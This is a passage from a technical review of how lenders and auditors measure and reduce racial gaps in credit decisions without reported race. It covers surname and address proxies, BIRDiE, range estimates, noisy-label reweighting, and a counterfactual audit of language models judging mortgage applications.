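If all four comparisons go the other way, labelling understates the gap. In real data, some comparisons usually go each way, and whether labelling overstates or understates the gap then depends on the sizes of the differences and on how many people have wrong labels.

The measured gap also depends on the cutoff for assigning race. Many auditors label only people whose estimated probability of belonging to a racial group exceeds a limit such as 80%, and drop the rest. This leaves mainly people from segregated areas, where race and income are most closely linked.

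Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that recorded race. The public file has no names, so they estimated race from the census tract alone, an area with a few thousand residents. Labelling overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, especially at higher cutoffs. The share of applicants without a label rose from 6.5% at a 50% cutoff to 63% at a 90% cutoff. Probability weighting understated the same gaps, because most applicants lived in tracts where lenders approved White people more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

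A low cutoff came closest to the truth, but Chen and colleagues attribute this to errors that happened to offset each other. The true gap can also fall outside the range between the labelling and probability-weighting estimates. In another of their examples, a lender approves Black applicants more often than White applicants with the same income, and the true gap is 10 points. Labelling gives 46 points, and probability weighting gives about 18 by the same arithmetic as before.

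These results support Baines and Courchane's finding on mortgages, but they don't show that the CFPB overstated Ally's gap. Dealers set the markups after meeting their customers, so they could have charged Black customers more than White customers with the same surname and address. If they did, probability weighting would have made the gap look smaller than it was.

### Regressions with estimated race

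Besides measuring raw gaps, auditors often use regression to estimate the racial gap among people who are alike in other ways. Xin and colleagues studied what happens when estimated race replaces reported race in a regression. A 2023 draft rule in Colorado would have required life insurers to run this kind of test every year, using BIFSG to estimate race.

The estimate for each labelled group is provably a mixture of the true figures for everyone who gets that label. In North Carolina, most mislabelled people are either White or labelled White, so the mixing pulls the minority groups' estimates towards the White one.

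To test this, they gave each of the 1.85 million voters the average monthly car insurance quote for their ZIP code, age and gender. The quotes are for a standard driver with good credit and a clean record, so racial gaps can arise only through ZIP code, age and gender. Xin and colleagues then measured each group's gap from White voters, first using reported race, then using estimated race with every quote replaced by the average for the voter's reported group, which isolates the mixing, and finally using estimated race with the actual quotes.

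| Extra monthly cost compared with White voters | Reported race | Mixing alone | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

Mixing alone shrinks the gap for Black voters by 36%, but the regression an auditor would run overstates it by 29%. After adjusting for age, gender and each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with estimated race ($2.27) than with reported race ($1.74). For Asian and Hispanic voters, the adjusted gaps were nearly the same with estimated race as with reported race.

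As in the two neighbourhoods of Chen and colleagues, the method inflates the gap because it exaggerates how segregated people are. Among ZIP codes of the same size, each additional 100 Black voters came with about 122 additional Black labels. The label Black therefore partly reflects living in a heavily Black ZIP code, where quotes tend to be higher. Insurance quotes are an unusually severe test because insurers use ZIP code directly to set prices. A credit grade depends mostly on the applicant's own records, so the inflation would probably be smaller.

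The proof that mixing always narrows the spread between groups also requires balanced errors, with as many Black people labelled White as White people labelled Black. The counts are 140,072 and 82,036, though Xin and colleagues call them comparatively balanced. Mixing still narrowed all four gaps.

### Loans with a better record of race

Zhang (2018), in *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies*, compared several ways of estimating race with the race that mortgage applicants had reported. BISG predicted reported race better than surname alone, location alone or a simpler combination of the two. But according to Xin and colleagues, Zhang also found that regressions with BISG labels tend to overstate racial gaps, as Baines and Courchane had.

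Small-business loans gave the opposite result. *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that BISG errors reduced the measured racial gap in approvals by 43%. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) gives the underlying figures. Among applications from 2017 to 2019 on the online marketplace Lendio, the gap was about 1.4 points using probability weighting with BISG and about 2.3 points using race estimated from images. Because the image-based figure is also an estimate, this comparison is weaker than one with reported race.

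The studies conflict less than they seem to. Zhang's result concerns labels, while the Lendio result concerns probability weighting. Chen and colleagues found both of these opposite errors in a single set of mortgages. An auditor who reads that BISG "overstates" or "understates" gaps needs to know which method produced the result.

Greenwald and colleagues also looked at how lending would change if regulators judged lenders by borrowers' self-identified race instead of BISG. Lending to Black borrowers would increase but shift towards affluent areas. BISG more often misses Black people in these areas, so loans to them add less to a lender's measured lending to Black borrowers when regulators use BISG.

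### A range instead of a number

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, argue that an auditor often should not report a single estimate of the racial gap. The lender's file links surnames and areas to approvals, and the census links surnames and areas to race, but neither links race to approvals. Many gaps therefore fit both files equally well, and more records of the same kind would not show which is correct.

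What an auditor can compute without further assumptions is the smallest and largest gap that fit. For each combination of surname and area:

- The number of approved Black applicants is at most the number of Black applicants or the number of approvals, whichever is smaller.
- It is at least the number of Black applicants plus the number of approvals minus the number of applicants, or zero if that is negative.

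In the two-surname file, 80 of the 100 applicants with surname A are Black and the lender approved 64, so it approved between 44 and 64 Black applicants with that name. For surname B, the range is 0 to 20. Altogether, the lender approved between 44 and 84 of the 100 Black applicants, and the rest of its 140 approvals went to White applicants. The gap in approval rates is therefore between 52 points in favour of White applicants and 28 points in favour of Black applicants.

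Better estimates of race narrow the range quickly. If 95% of the people with surname A and 5% of those with surname B were Black, the same approval rates by race would give a range of 8 to 28 points. An auditor could then be sure that the lender approved White applicants more often, without assuming anything about why.

Kallus and colleagues tried the method on 14,903 mortgage applications from people with incomes up to $100,000. They estimated race from county, income or both, since the file had no names. All the resulting ranges contained the true gap, but they were wide and also contained zero. Kallus and colleagues then assumed that the link between race and approval changes smoothly with income, which narrowed the income-based range enough to suggest that lenders approved White applicants at least about as often as Black applicants. The size of the gap remained unclear.

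Ranges based on BISG should be narrower because surnames add information about race. With two races, a lender with six grades could compute a range for each grade compared with all the others combined.

### An estimate that relies on surnames

McCartan and colleagues estimate the disparity as a single number using BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation). The method assumes that surname makes no difference to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same area. It allows race itself to make a difference, which probability weighting rules out.

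Under that assumption, the difference between surnames A and B must come from their racial mix. Let b be the approval rate for Black applicants and w the rate for White applicants:

0.8b + 0.2w = 64%

0.2b + 0.8w = 76%

The solution is b = 60% and w = 80%, the true rates. Real data has thousands of surnames, which gives many more equations than unknowns. Solving them directly can give impossible answers, such as a negative approval rate, because of chance variation.

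BIRDiE avoids this by estimating each group's approval rate from the BISG probabilities, using those rates to revise the probabilities, and repeating until the figures settle. In the two-surname file, BISG gives every applicant with surname A an 80% probability of being Black. BIRDiE revises this to 89% for refused applicants and 75% for approved ones. Probability weighting with the revised figures gives the correct gap of 20 points.

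McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on their million North Carolina voters by estimating the gap between the shares of Black and White voters registered as Democrats. The true gap was 54.6 percentage points. Probability weighting gave 24.1 points and labelling gave 32.5. Two versions of BIRDiE came much closer, at 47.9 and 48.5, but were still more than six points low. Party registration also differs far more by race than most lending outcomes do.

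The method handles any number of outcomes. The voter test had four, including no party affiliation, and a lender could use the same method to estimate how applicants of each race are distributed across its credit grades. The lender could also estimate the racial gap among applicants with similar creditworthiness.

Nobody can check the surname assumption from the lender's own file. Suppose the lender in the two-surname example had approved 64% of people with surname A and 76% of people with surname B, whatever their race. Its file would look the same, but the true gap would be 7.2 points. Probability weighting would estimate that gap correctly, and BIRDiE's estimate of 20 points would be nearly three times as large.

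| Method | Gap in the two-surname file | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 12 points | The labels are correct |
| Probability weighting | 7.2 points | Race makes no difference among people with the same surname and area |
| BIRDiE | 20 points | Surname makes no difference among people of the same race and area |
| Range of possible gaps | −28 to 52 points | The estimated probabilities of race are correct |

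The choice depends on how the lender makes decisions. A loan officer who reads names may react to them directly, which would violate BIRDiE's assumption. A scoring model that never sees names avoids that problem, but surnames can still be correlated with differences within a racial group. Among Asian applicants, for instance, surnames often indicate the family's country of origin, which may be related to income.

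McCartan and colleagues suggest sorting surnames into more specific origins, such as Japanese or Irish, and rerunning BIRDiE with that information. If the estimate hardly changes, the assumption is more believable. A sensible audit would report the range and both estimates, since a gap that appears under every assumption is much harder for the lender to dispute.

### Changing only the neighbourhood

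An auditor with access to the lender's model can avoid estimating anyone's race by changing an input and checking whether the decision changes. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) did this with four language models that they asked to judge mortgage applications.

The audit used real applications from 2023 that lenders had refused, all for homes in census tracts where at least half the residents were Black or Hispanic, or at least 30% were Asian. Each model received the original application, which included the tract's income level and minority share. It then received the same application with those two figures taken from a tract in the same metropolitan area that was at least 70% White and had a similar income level. This produced 8,373 pairs in five states.

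The applicant's income, debts and loan are identical within a pair, so any difference has to come from the two neighbourhood figures. Agarwal and colleagues also repeated the test with added instructions, for example to ignore the neighbourhood or to act as a fair lending examiner. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model refused the minority-tract version, averaged over states and groups.

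| Model | No extra instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as an examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama Open Finance 8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | near 0 | 1.8 |

The largest gap was for Hispanic tracts in New York, where Llama 3.1 refused 54.7% of the minority-tract versions and 34.0% of the others. No instruction removed the gap in every model, and some widened it.

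The models also had to pick reasons for each refusal from a standard list. Mistral's decisions were almost the same for the two versions, but its reasons differed. Among New York applications from Hispanic tracts that it refused in both versions, it gave "other" as a reason for 51.3% of the minority-tract versions and 7.7% of the White-tract ones. That reason gives an applicant little to act on. Llama Open Finance cited credit history more often for minority tracts in several states, although the applications contained no credit history.

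These figures probably overstate the gaps a lender's own system would produce. The models were small and far weaker than the best current ones, and they were given no credit scores, so the neighbourhood may have counted for more than it would in a full application. Agarwal and colleagues also used a message format that the models were not trained on, which may have made the instructions less effective. They used only applications that lenders had refused, so the gaps may differ among stronger applicants.

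The design works for any credit model that uses an address. A lender could change the ZIP code on each application, run its model again and count how many applicants move to a different grade. But the test holds income, debts and credit history fixed, and these account for much of the racial gap in credit. A model that ignores addresses would pass with a gap of zero, even if it gave Black applicants much worse grades than White applicants.

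## Reweighting with estimated race or with no race data

A lender that estimates race for an audit can use the same estimates in the formula for the weights. The formula accepts any group labels, so it still produces weights when many of the labels are wrong.

### Weights computed from a race proxy

Suppose a proxy is applied to the earlier file of 800 White and 200 Black borrowers with three grades, and it labels 70% of the Black borrowers and 10% of the White borrowers as Black, whatever their grade. It labels 220 people as Black, 140 of whom are actually Black. Of the 220, 34.1% have a high grade, compared with 48.1% of the 780 people labelled White. The lender therefore measures a gap of 14 percentage points, when the true gap is 25.

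With estimated race, the weights for the high, middle and low grades are 1.32, 1 and 0.65 for people labelled Black, and 0.94, 1 and 1.18 for people labelled White. With true race, they are 1.8, 1 and 0.5 for Black borrowers, and 0.9, 1 and 1.33 for White borrowers.

| Borrowers | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, before weighting | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| White, before weighting | 50% | 35% | 15% |
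| Labelled Black, after weighting | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Labelled White, after weighting | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Black, after weighting | 30.9% | 35.9% | 33.2% |
| White, after weighting | 48.4% | 34.8% | 16.8% |

Reweighting removes the gap in high grades between the labelled groups, but the gap by true race is still 17.5 points, only 30% smaller than before. The wrong labels make the gap look smaller than it is, so the weights are too close to 1. Mislabelled borrowers also get the wrong group's weight. The 40 White borrowers with a high grade who are labelled Black count 1.32 times each, while the 15 Black borrowers with a high grade who are labelled White count only 0.94 times each.

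### Why the lender cannot see the remaining gap

The remaining gap is within the labelled groups. Among people labelled Black, the weighted share with a high grade is 35% for Black borrowers and 60% for White borrowers. Among people labelled White, the shares are 22% and 47%. Both labelled groups average 45%, and the file has no field that distinguishes Black from White borrowers within each group.

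If the lender checks its weighted data with the same proxy for race, it will find a gap of exactly zero, because it chose the weights to produce that result. The trained model can also pass an audit that uses this proxy. For example, if the lender labels people by ZIP code and the model also uses ZIP code, the model can learn the balanced shares for each labelled group.

If the model's inputs are unrelated to the labelling errors, the audit will still show a gap, but the shrinkage explained earlier will make a 17.5-point gap look like 9.8 points.

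The range method of Kallus and colleagues shows that the true gap can be large even when the measured gap is zero. Suppose the model gives a high grade to 45% of each labelled group. If the lender knows only how many Black people each labelled group contains, the true gap could be anywhere from 44 percentage points in favour of White borrowers to 43 in favour of Black borrowers.

### ZIP areas and errors that depend on the grade

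Some lenders and researchers know only the borrower's three-digit ZIP area, which can hold hundreds of thousands of people of every race. Suppose the areas labelled Black contain 40% of the Black borrowers and 15% of the White borrowers. The measured gap is then only 6.3 points, so the weights are all close to 1 and reweighting barely changes the true gap.

The proxy's errors may also depend on the borrower's grade. Black borrowers with high grades may live in mostly White areas more often than other Black borrowers, so a proxy based on addresses would miss a larger share of them. For example, it might label as Black 50% of Black borrowers with a high grade, 70% with a middle grade and 82.5% with a low grade, as well as 7%, 10% and 20% of White borrowers in those grades. The overall rates would still be 70% and 10%. The last row of the table shows the opposite pattern, in which the proxy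 is best at finding Black borrowers with high grades.

| Proxy | Measured gap before weighting | True gap after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 25.0 points | 0 points |
| 70% and 10%, whatever the grade | 14.0 points | 17.5 points |
| Three-digit ZIP area | 6.3 points | 23.7 points |
| 70% and 10%, misses more Black borrowers with high grades | 26.8 points | 11.1 points |
| 70% and 10%, misses more Black borrowers with low grades | 3.5 points | 23.0 points |

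In every row, the true gap before weighting is 25 points and the measured gap after weighting is zero. The fourth row is the most misleading, because the original gap measured with the proxy is almost correct, yet weighting with the proxy still leaves a true gap of 11 points. Similarly, the fall in unfairness that Chin measured with regional labels could correspond to a much smaller change by true race.

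Saini and colleagues' genetic search would have the same problem if it used a proxy for race, because it would look for weights that close the gap measured with the proxy.

### Race probabilities in place of labels

A lender could keep each borrower's estimated race probabilities instead of assigning the borrower to one group. It would add up these probabilities to estimate the size of each cell, then give each borrower an average of the Black and White weights for their grade, weighted by the borrower's probabilities. This requires only a probability for each borrower.

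In the example, a person labelled Black has a 63.6% chance of being Black, and a person labelled White has a 7.7% chance of being Black. Adding up these probabilities gives an estimate that 38.3% of Black borrowers have a high grade, when the real share is 25%. The resulting weights reduce the true gap only from 25 to 22.6 points, which is worse than using the labels directly. The probabilities don't account for grade, even though among people with the same label, those with high grades are less likely to be Black.

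Better probabilities would not narrow the gap in this example. Suppose the lender knew that only 46.7% of people labelled Black with a high grade are Black. It could then average the true weights of 1.8 and 0.9 in that proportion, which gives 1.32. This is the same weight it got by counting labels, and the same holds in every cell, so the true gap is again 17.5 points. Averaging shifts part of each Black borrower's extra weight to White borrowers with the same label and grade. This loss would be small only if nearly all the probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

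### Correcting the weights with a small sample

A lender can do much better if it knows the race of a sample of its borrowers, for example from a voluntary survey. The sample gives the proxy's error rates, here 70% and 10%. The number of Black borrowers in each grade then follows from the labels for the whole file:

Black borrowers in a grade = (number labelled Black − 10% of everyone in the grade) / (70% − 10%)

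For the high grade this is (75 − 45) / 0.6 = 50, the true number. The lender can therefore compute the true weights, but it still does not know which borrowers should get them. It can instead choose a weight u for people labelled Black and a weight v for people labelled White, so that each race gets the right weight on average:

0.7u + 0.3v = true weight for Black borrowers with that grade

0.1u + 0.9v = true weight for White borrowers with that grade

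For the high grade, the true weights are 1.8 and 0.9, which gives u = 2.25 and v = 0.75. For the low grade, u is 0.08 and v is 1.47. The 50 Black borrowers with a high grade now count as 35 × 2.25 + 15 × 0.75 = 90 people, the same as with true race. The other cells also match, so the true gap is zero.

These weights would fail an audit that used the same proxy, since 67% of people labelled Black and 38% of people labelled White have a high grade in the weighted data. The weights have to favour people labelled Black this strongly because the proxy misses 30% of Black borrowers.

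| Method | What the lender needs | True gap in high grades |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | Nothing | 25 points |
| Weights from labels | A label for each borrower | 17.5 points |
| Weights averaged over race probabilities | A probability for each borrower | 22.6 points |
| The same, with probabilities that account for the grade | The true share of Black borrowers in each label and grade | 17.5 points |
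| Corrected weights | Labels and their error rates | 0 points |

The correction reduces the effective sample size of the Black borrowers to about 130, compared with 159 when race is known. It also requires accurate error rates. A sample containing 500 Black borrowers would measure the 70% to within about four points, and a four-point error would leave a gap of two or three points in either direction.

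Weaker proxies cause a harder problem because they can require negative weights. If the proxy labelled only 65% of Black borrowers correctly, about the same share as in the North Carolina test by Xin and colleagues, the weight for borrowers with a low grade whom the proxy labelled Black would have to be slightly negative. Training with a negative weight pushes the model towards predicting the wrong grade for that borrower.

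If errors depend on the grade, the lender needs separate error rates for each grade. A random sample of 1,000 borrowers from this lender would include only about 50 Black borrowers with a high grade. Uneven survey response rates, described earlier, would also distort the estimates. The correction guarantees balance only in the training data. A model trained on that data behaves as it would with the true weights only if the errors are unrelated to the model's inputs within each race and grade. That is doubtful when the proxy uses addresses and the inputs include income.

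### Methods built for noisy labels

Other methods limit the gap between groups in the model's predictions instead of weighting its training data. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) proved in *Noise-tolerant fair classification* that a lender with two groups can set such a limit using the shrinkage rule for labelled groups, as long as the errors in the group labels are unrelated to the features and outcomes.

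In the example, the labelled groups are 63.6% and 7.7% Black, so the measured gap is 56% of the true gap. A lender that wants a true gap of at most 5 points should limit the measured gap to 2.8 points. Under these assumptions, a measured gap of zero means a true gap of zero, because the labelled groups contain different proportions of each race and can have the same average only if the two races do. A lender could therefore close the whole gap without knowing the error rates.

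In the weighted data, by contrast, a measured gap of zero left a true gap of 17.5 points, because the weights depend on the proxy's race labels. After weighting, a Black borrower with a high grade counts for more if the proxy labelled her correctly, so the proxy's errors become related to the grades. Limiting a model's predictions does not create this link if the model has no access to the labels or the fields used to produce them.

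Lamy and colleagues tested the rule on the COMPAS criminal justice data by reversing the recorded race of 15% of people at random. When they ignored the errors, the trained model far exceeded the permitted gap. Scaling the limit brought the gap close to the target with only a small loss of accuracy. Trying to repair the labels first reduced accuracy much more.

They also tested the method on data from 3,738 law students, after changing the recorded race of a fifth of one group. It again met the target, and it still worked when the estimated error rate was moderately wrong. The proof covers only two groups, and noisier labels require more data for the result to hold on new applicants.

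*Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) also provides guarantees for training with wrong labels. Its tests used error rates of 30% for one group and 10% for the other, the same as in the three-grade example. On census income data and COMPAS, its models were fairer than models trained without a fairness constraint.

*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) takes a more cautious approach, requiring the model to be fair for every set of groups close enough to the labelled ones, or for groups defined by probabilities. The lender has to know how wrong the labels could be.

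Protecting against the worst case can reduce accuracy. Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, compared 14 methods on four data sets, none of them about loans. They reversed the recorded sex of between 10% and 90% of people and measured the gap in error rates by true sex. Both robust methods had poor accuracy on every data set. Ordinary reweighting was one of the four methods that did consistently well, and its fairness stayed stable as more people's recorded sex was reversed.

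That result is weaker evidence for reweighting than it looks. When half the labels are reversed at random, they contain no information about group membership, so every weight is close to 1 and the model is in effect unweighted. If the gaps are still small in that case, the weights cannot be the cause. Reversing 90% of the labels is no harder a test than reversing 10%, because it is equivalent to reversing 10% and swapping the two groups' names, which leaves the weights unchanged. Ghosh and colleagues also measured error rates, which can be equal across groups even when the groups' shares of each grade differ.

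Adjusting decisions after training is riskier when race labels are noisy. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) cites a result by Awasthi and colleagues that adjustments for equalized odds get worse quickly as the group data become less accurate.

### Training without any group data

Other methods use no race data, real or estimated. The best known is distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) applied to fairness. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so a small group with large losses has little influence on the model. DRO considers every reweighting of the data within a set distance of the original and minimizes the loss under the one that makes it largest.

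In practice, the method sets a threshold, ignores every example whose loss is below it, and squares the excess for the rest. In one simulation, the threshold was 0.95. With the loss used earlier, this means ignoring every example whose actual outcome got a probability above 39% from the model. An example whose actual outcome got a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.30 and contributes (2.30 − 0.95)², or 1.82.

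The user has to choose the size of the smallest group to protect, for example 20% of the population. The worst-case loss is then an upper limit on the average loss of any group at least that large, so reducing it lowers the limit for all of them. The limit is only useful if losses differ more between groups than within them.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested DRO on a text autocomplete system trained on tweets in African American English and Standard American English. DRO raised the median satisfaction of the minority users from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale. They call the method unsuitable for loan decisions because the groups it protects may not be those that have suffered discrimination.

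DRO can also concentrate on mislabelled examples. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) introduces adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), which is designed to avoid this. ARL trains two models against each other. One predicts the outcome, while the other uses each person's features and outcome to predict where errors will be large, and raises the weights there. The second model is kept simple so that it can raise weights only for recognisable types of people, not for scattered individuals.

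Lahoti and colleagues measured AUC separately for groups defined by race and sex. The table shows the lowest AUC of any group.

| Data | No weights | Weights from known group and outcome | DRO | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.867 | 0.877 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| Law school | 0.790 | 0.784 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.678 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

The weights in the third column give every combination of group and outcome the same total weight, so they are related to Kamiran and Calders' weights but not identical. ARL beat the third-column weights on two data sets without using race or sex. On COMPAS, ARL did slightly worse than using no weights, which Lahoti and colleagues attribute to unreliable labels and to features that predict race poorly. On three of the four data sets in Ghosh and colleagues' comparison, ARL matched methods that used group data.

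*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, describes later methods that train several reference models and give more weight to people most of those models misclassify. According to the survey, better results for the worst-served group do not guarantee smaller gaps between groups, although some studies have found smaller gaps in error rates.

*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) describes a model that sorts people into groups it learns and trains a separate classifier for each. How far the result falls short of what true group data would allow depends on how much the learned groups differ from the real ones, which a lender without race data cannot measure. If the learned groups did match race, the lender would be scoring Black and White applicants with different models, which would look much like disparate treatment.

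### Unexpected defaults in a credit model

In lending, a model's worst predictions are mostly for borrowers who default unexpectedly. Suppose a model gives a borrower a 10% risk of default. Her loss is 0.11 if she repays, far below the threshold of 0.95, and 2.30 if she defaults. A borrower who repays would exceed the threshold only if the model had estimated her risk at above 61%, which is rare in consumer credit. DRO would therefore concentrate on defaulters of every race, and training would raise everyone's estimated risk.

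In the earlier pool of 1,000 applicants, 80 White and 40 Black applicants would default. Everyone with extra weight would be one of these defaulters, so two thirds of them would be White. ARL could do something similar, because its second model takes the outcome as an input. On the census income data, ARL gave a high weight to everyone with the rarer outcome, and the weights clustered near 1 and near 4.

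Suppose the lender gave every defaulter in the pool a weight of 4 and everyone else a weight of 1. The average estimated risk would rise from 20% to 50% for Black applicants and from 10% to 31% for White applicants, widening the gap from 10 to 19 percentage points. If the lender set grades by fixed bands of estimated risk, both groups would get worse grades. If it moved the bands so that each grade kept its share of applicants, grades would hardly change, because giving all defaulters the same weight has little effect on how applicants rank.

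Even if these methods achieve their aim of more accurate predictions for the worst-served group, that might not help the group. At the online lender that Coots and colleagues audited, a more accurate model would have approved fewer Black applicants. ARL might still improve the ranking of borrowers within a group with unusual credit histories, which would help those who repay, but none of these experiments tested that on loans.

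### Checking individual fields

A lender without race data can still examine its inputs. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how US lenders do this. Most firms first ask whether each field has an intuitive link to creditworthiness, then check whether it is highly correlated with a protected attribute. Lenders often keep red, yellow and green lists. Red fields are banned, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear link to credit. The interviews took place before the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, so practice may have changed.

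A lender can do a basic version of this check with census figures, without knowing any borrower's race. It can measure how closely a field tracks the racial make-up of borrowers' ZIP areas, then retrain the model without the field and see how much accuracy drops. Unlike a credit score, a field that tracks neighbourhood racial make-up and adds almost nothing to the forecast is a good candidate for removal.

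An average correlation can miss a field with one very revealing value. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test that looks for the value or range of a field where the group is most concentrated. Sharma works at the online lender Upstart, but the paper does not describe the company's practice. The strength of the evidence is:

evidence = odds of being in the group at that value / odds in the whole file

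Suppose 60% of borrowers with some occupation are Black, compared with 20% of all borrowers. The odds are 1.5 and 0.25, so the evidence, which is their ratio, is 6. Sharma compares odds because a fixed cutoff on the group's share treats small groups differently. A rule that flags a field only when 95% of people with some value belong to the group requires evidence of 19 if the group is half the file and about 614 if it is 3% of the file.

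The test works with estimated race, but the estimates pull every figure towards the average. If race probabilities were based on the labels from the 70% and 10% proxy, the occupation would appear only 33% Black, and the evidence would appear to be 2 instead of 6. Sharma therefore recommends a lower cutoff when race is estimated. The lender has to choose the cutoff, and Sharma suggests using accepted fields such as credit scores as a reference. The test also covers one field at a time, so it may miss fields that look harmless separately but reveal race together.

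Sharma adjusts a field that fails instead of dropping it. A second model computes a correction from the borrower's other fields and is trained to make the adjusted field reveal less about group membership. For example, a lender might cap the length of credit history so that very high values no longer identify older people. On synthetic and public data, the adjusted fields revealed less about the group, and models that used them predicted better than models that dropped the fields. The lender needs real or estimated group data to train the second model, but not to score applicants. Hurlin and colleagues also identify the variables that make a score unfair, but their tests require the protected attribute.

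Removing all group information can lower a model's AUC and widen the gap in error rates between groups. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports tests, on the Taiwanese credit card data, of a method that makes a model's internal summary of each customer independent of group membership. The method reduced the gap in approvals from about 7 points to 1, but AUC fell from 0.75 to about 0.68 and the gap in error rates rose from about 8 points to between 11 and 16. A milder version, which removed only the group information that remained among customers with the same outcome, reduced the gap in approvals to 3 or 4 points and kept the gap in error rates at about 8 points, with an AUC of about 0.71.

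The lender can measure how much accuracy it loses by dropping a field and compare grades between mostly Black and mostly White areas before and after. But it cannot tell whether the gap between Black and White borrowers has narrowed, because grades could become more equal between areas while Black borrowers still got worse grades than their White neighbours. Ghosh and colleagues similarly found that ARL can work without group data, but that a lender needs some reliable group data to check whether it does, and needs such data again after deployment because the applicants may change.
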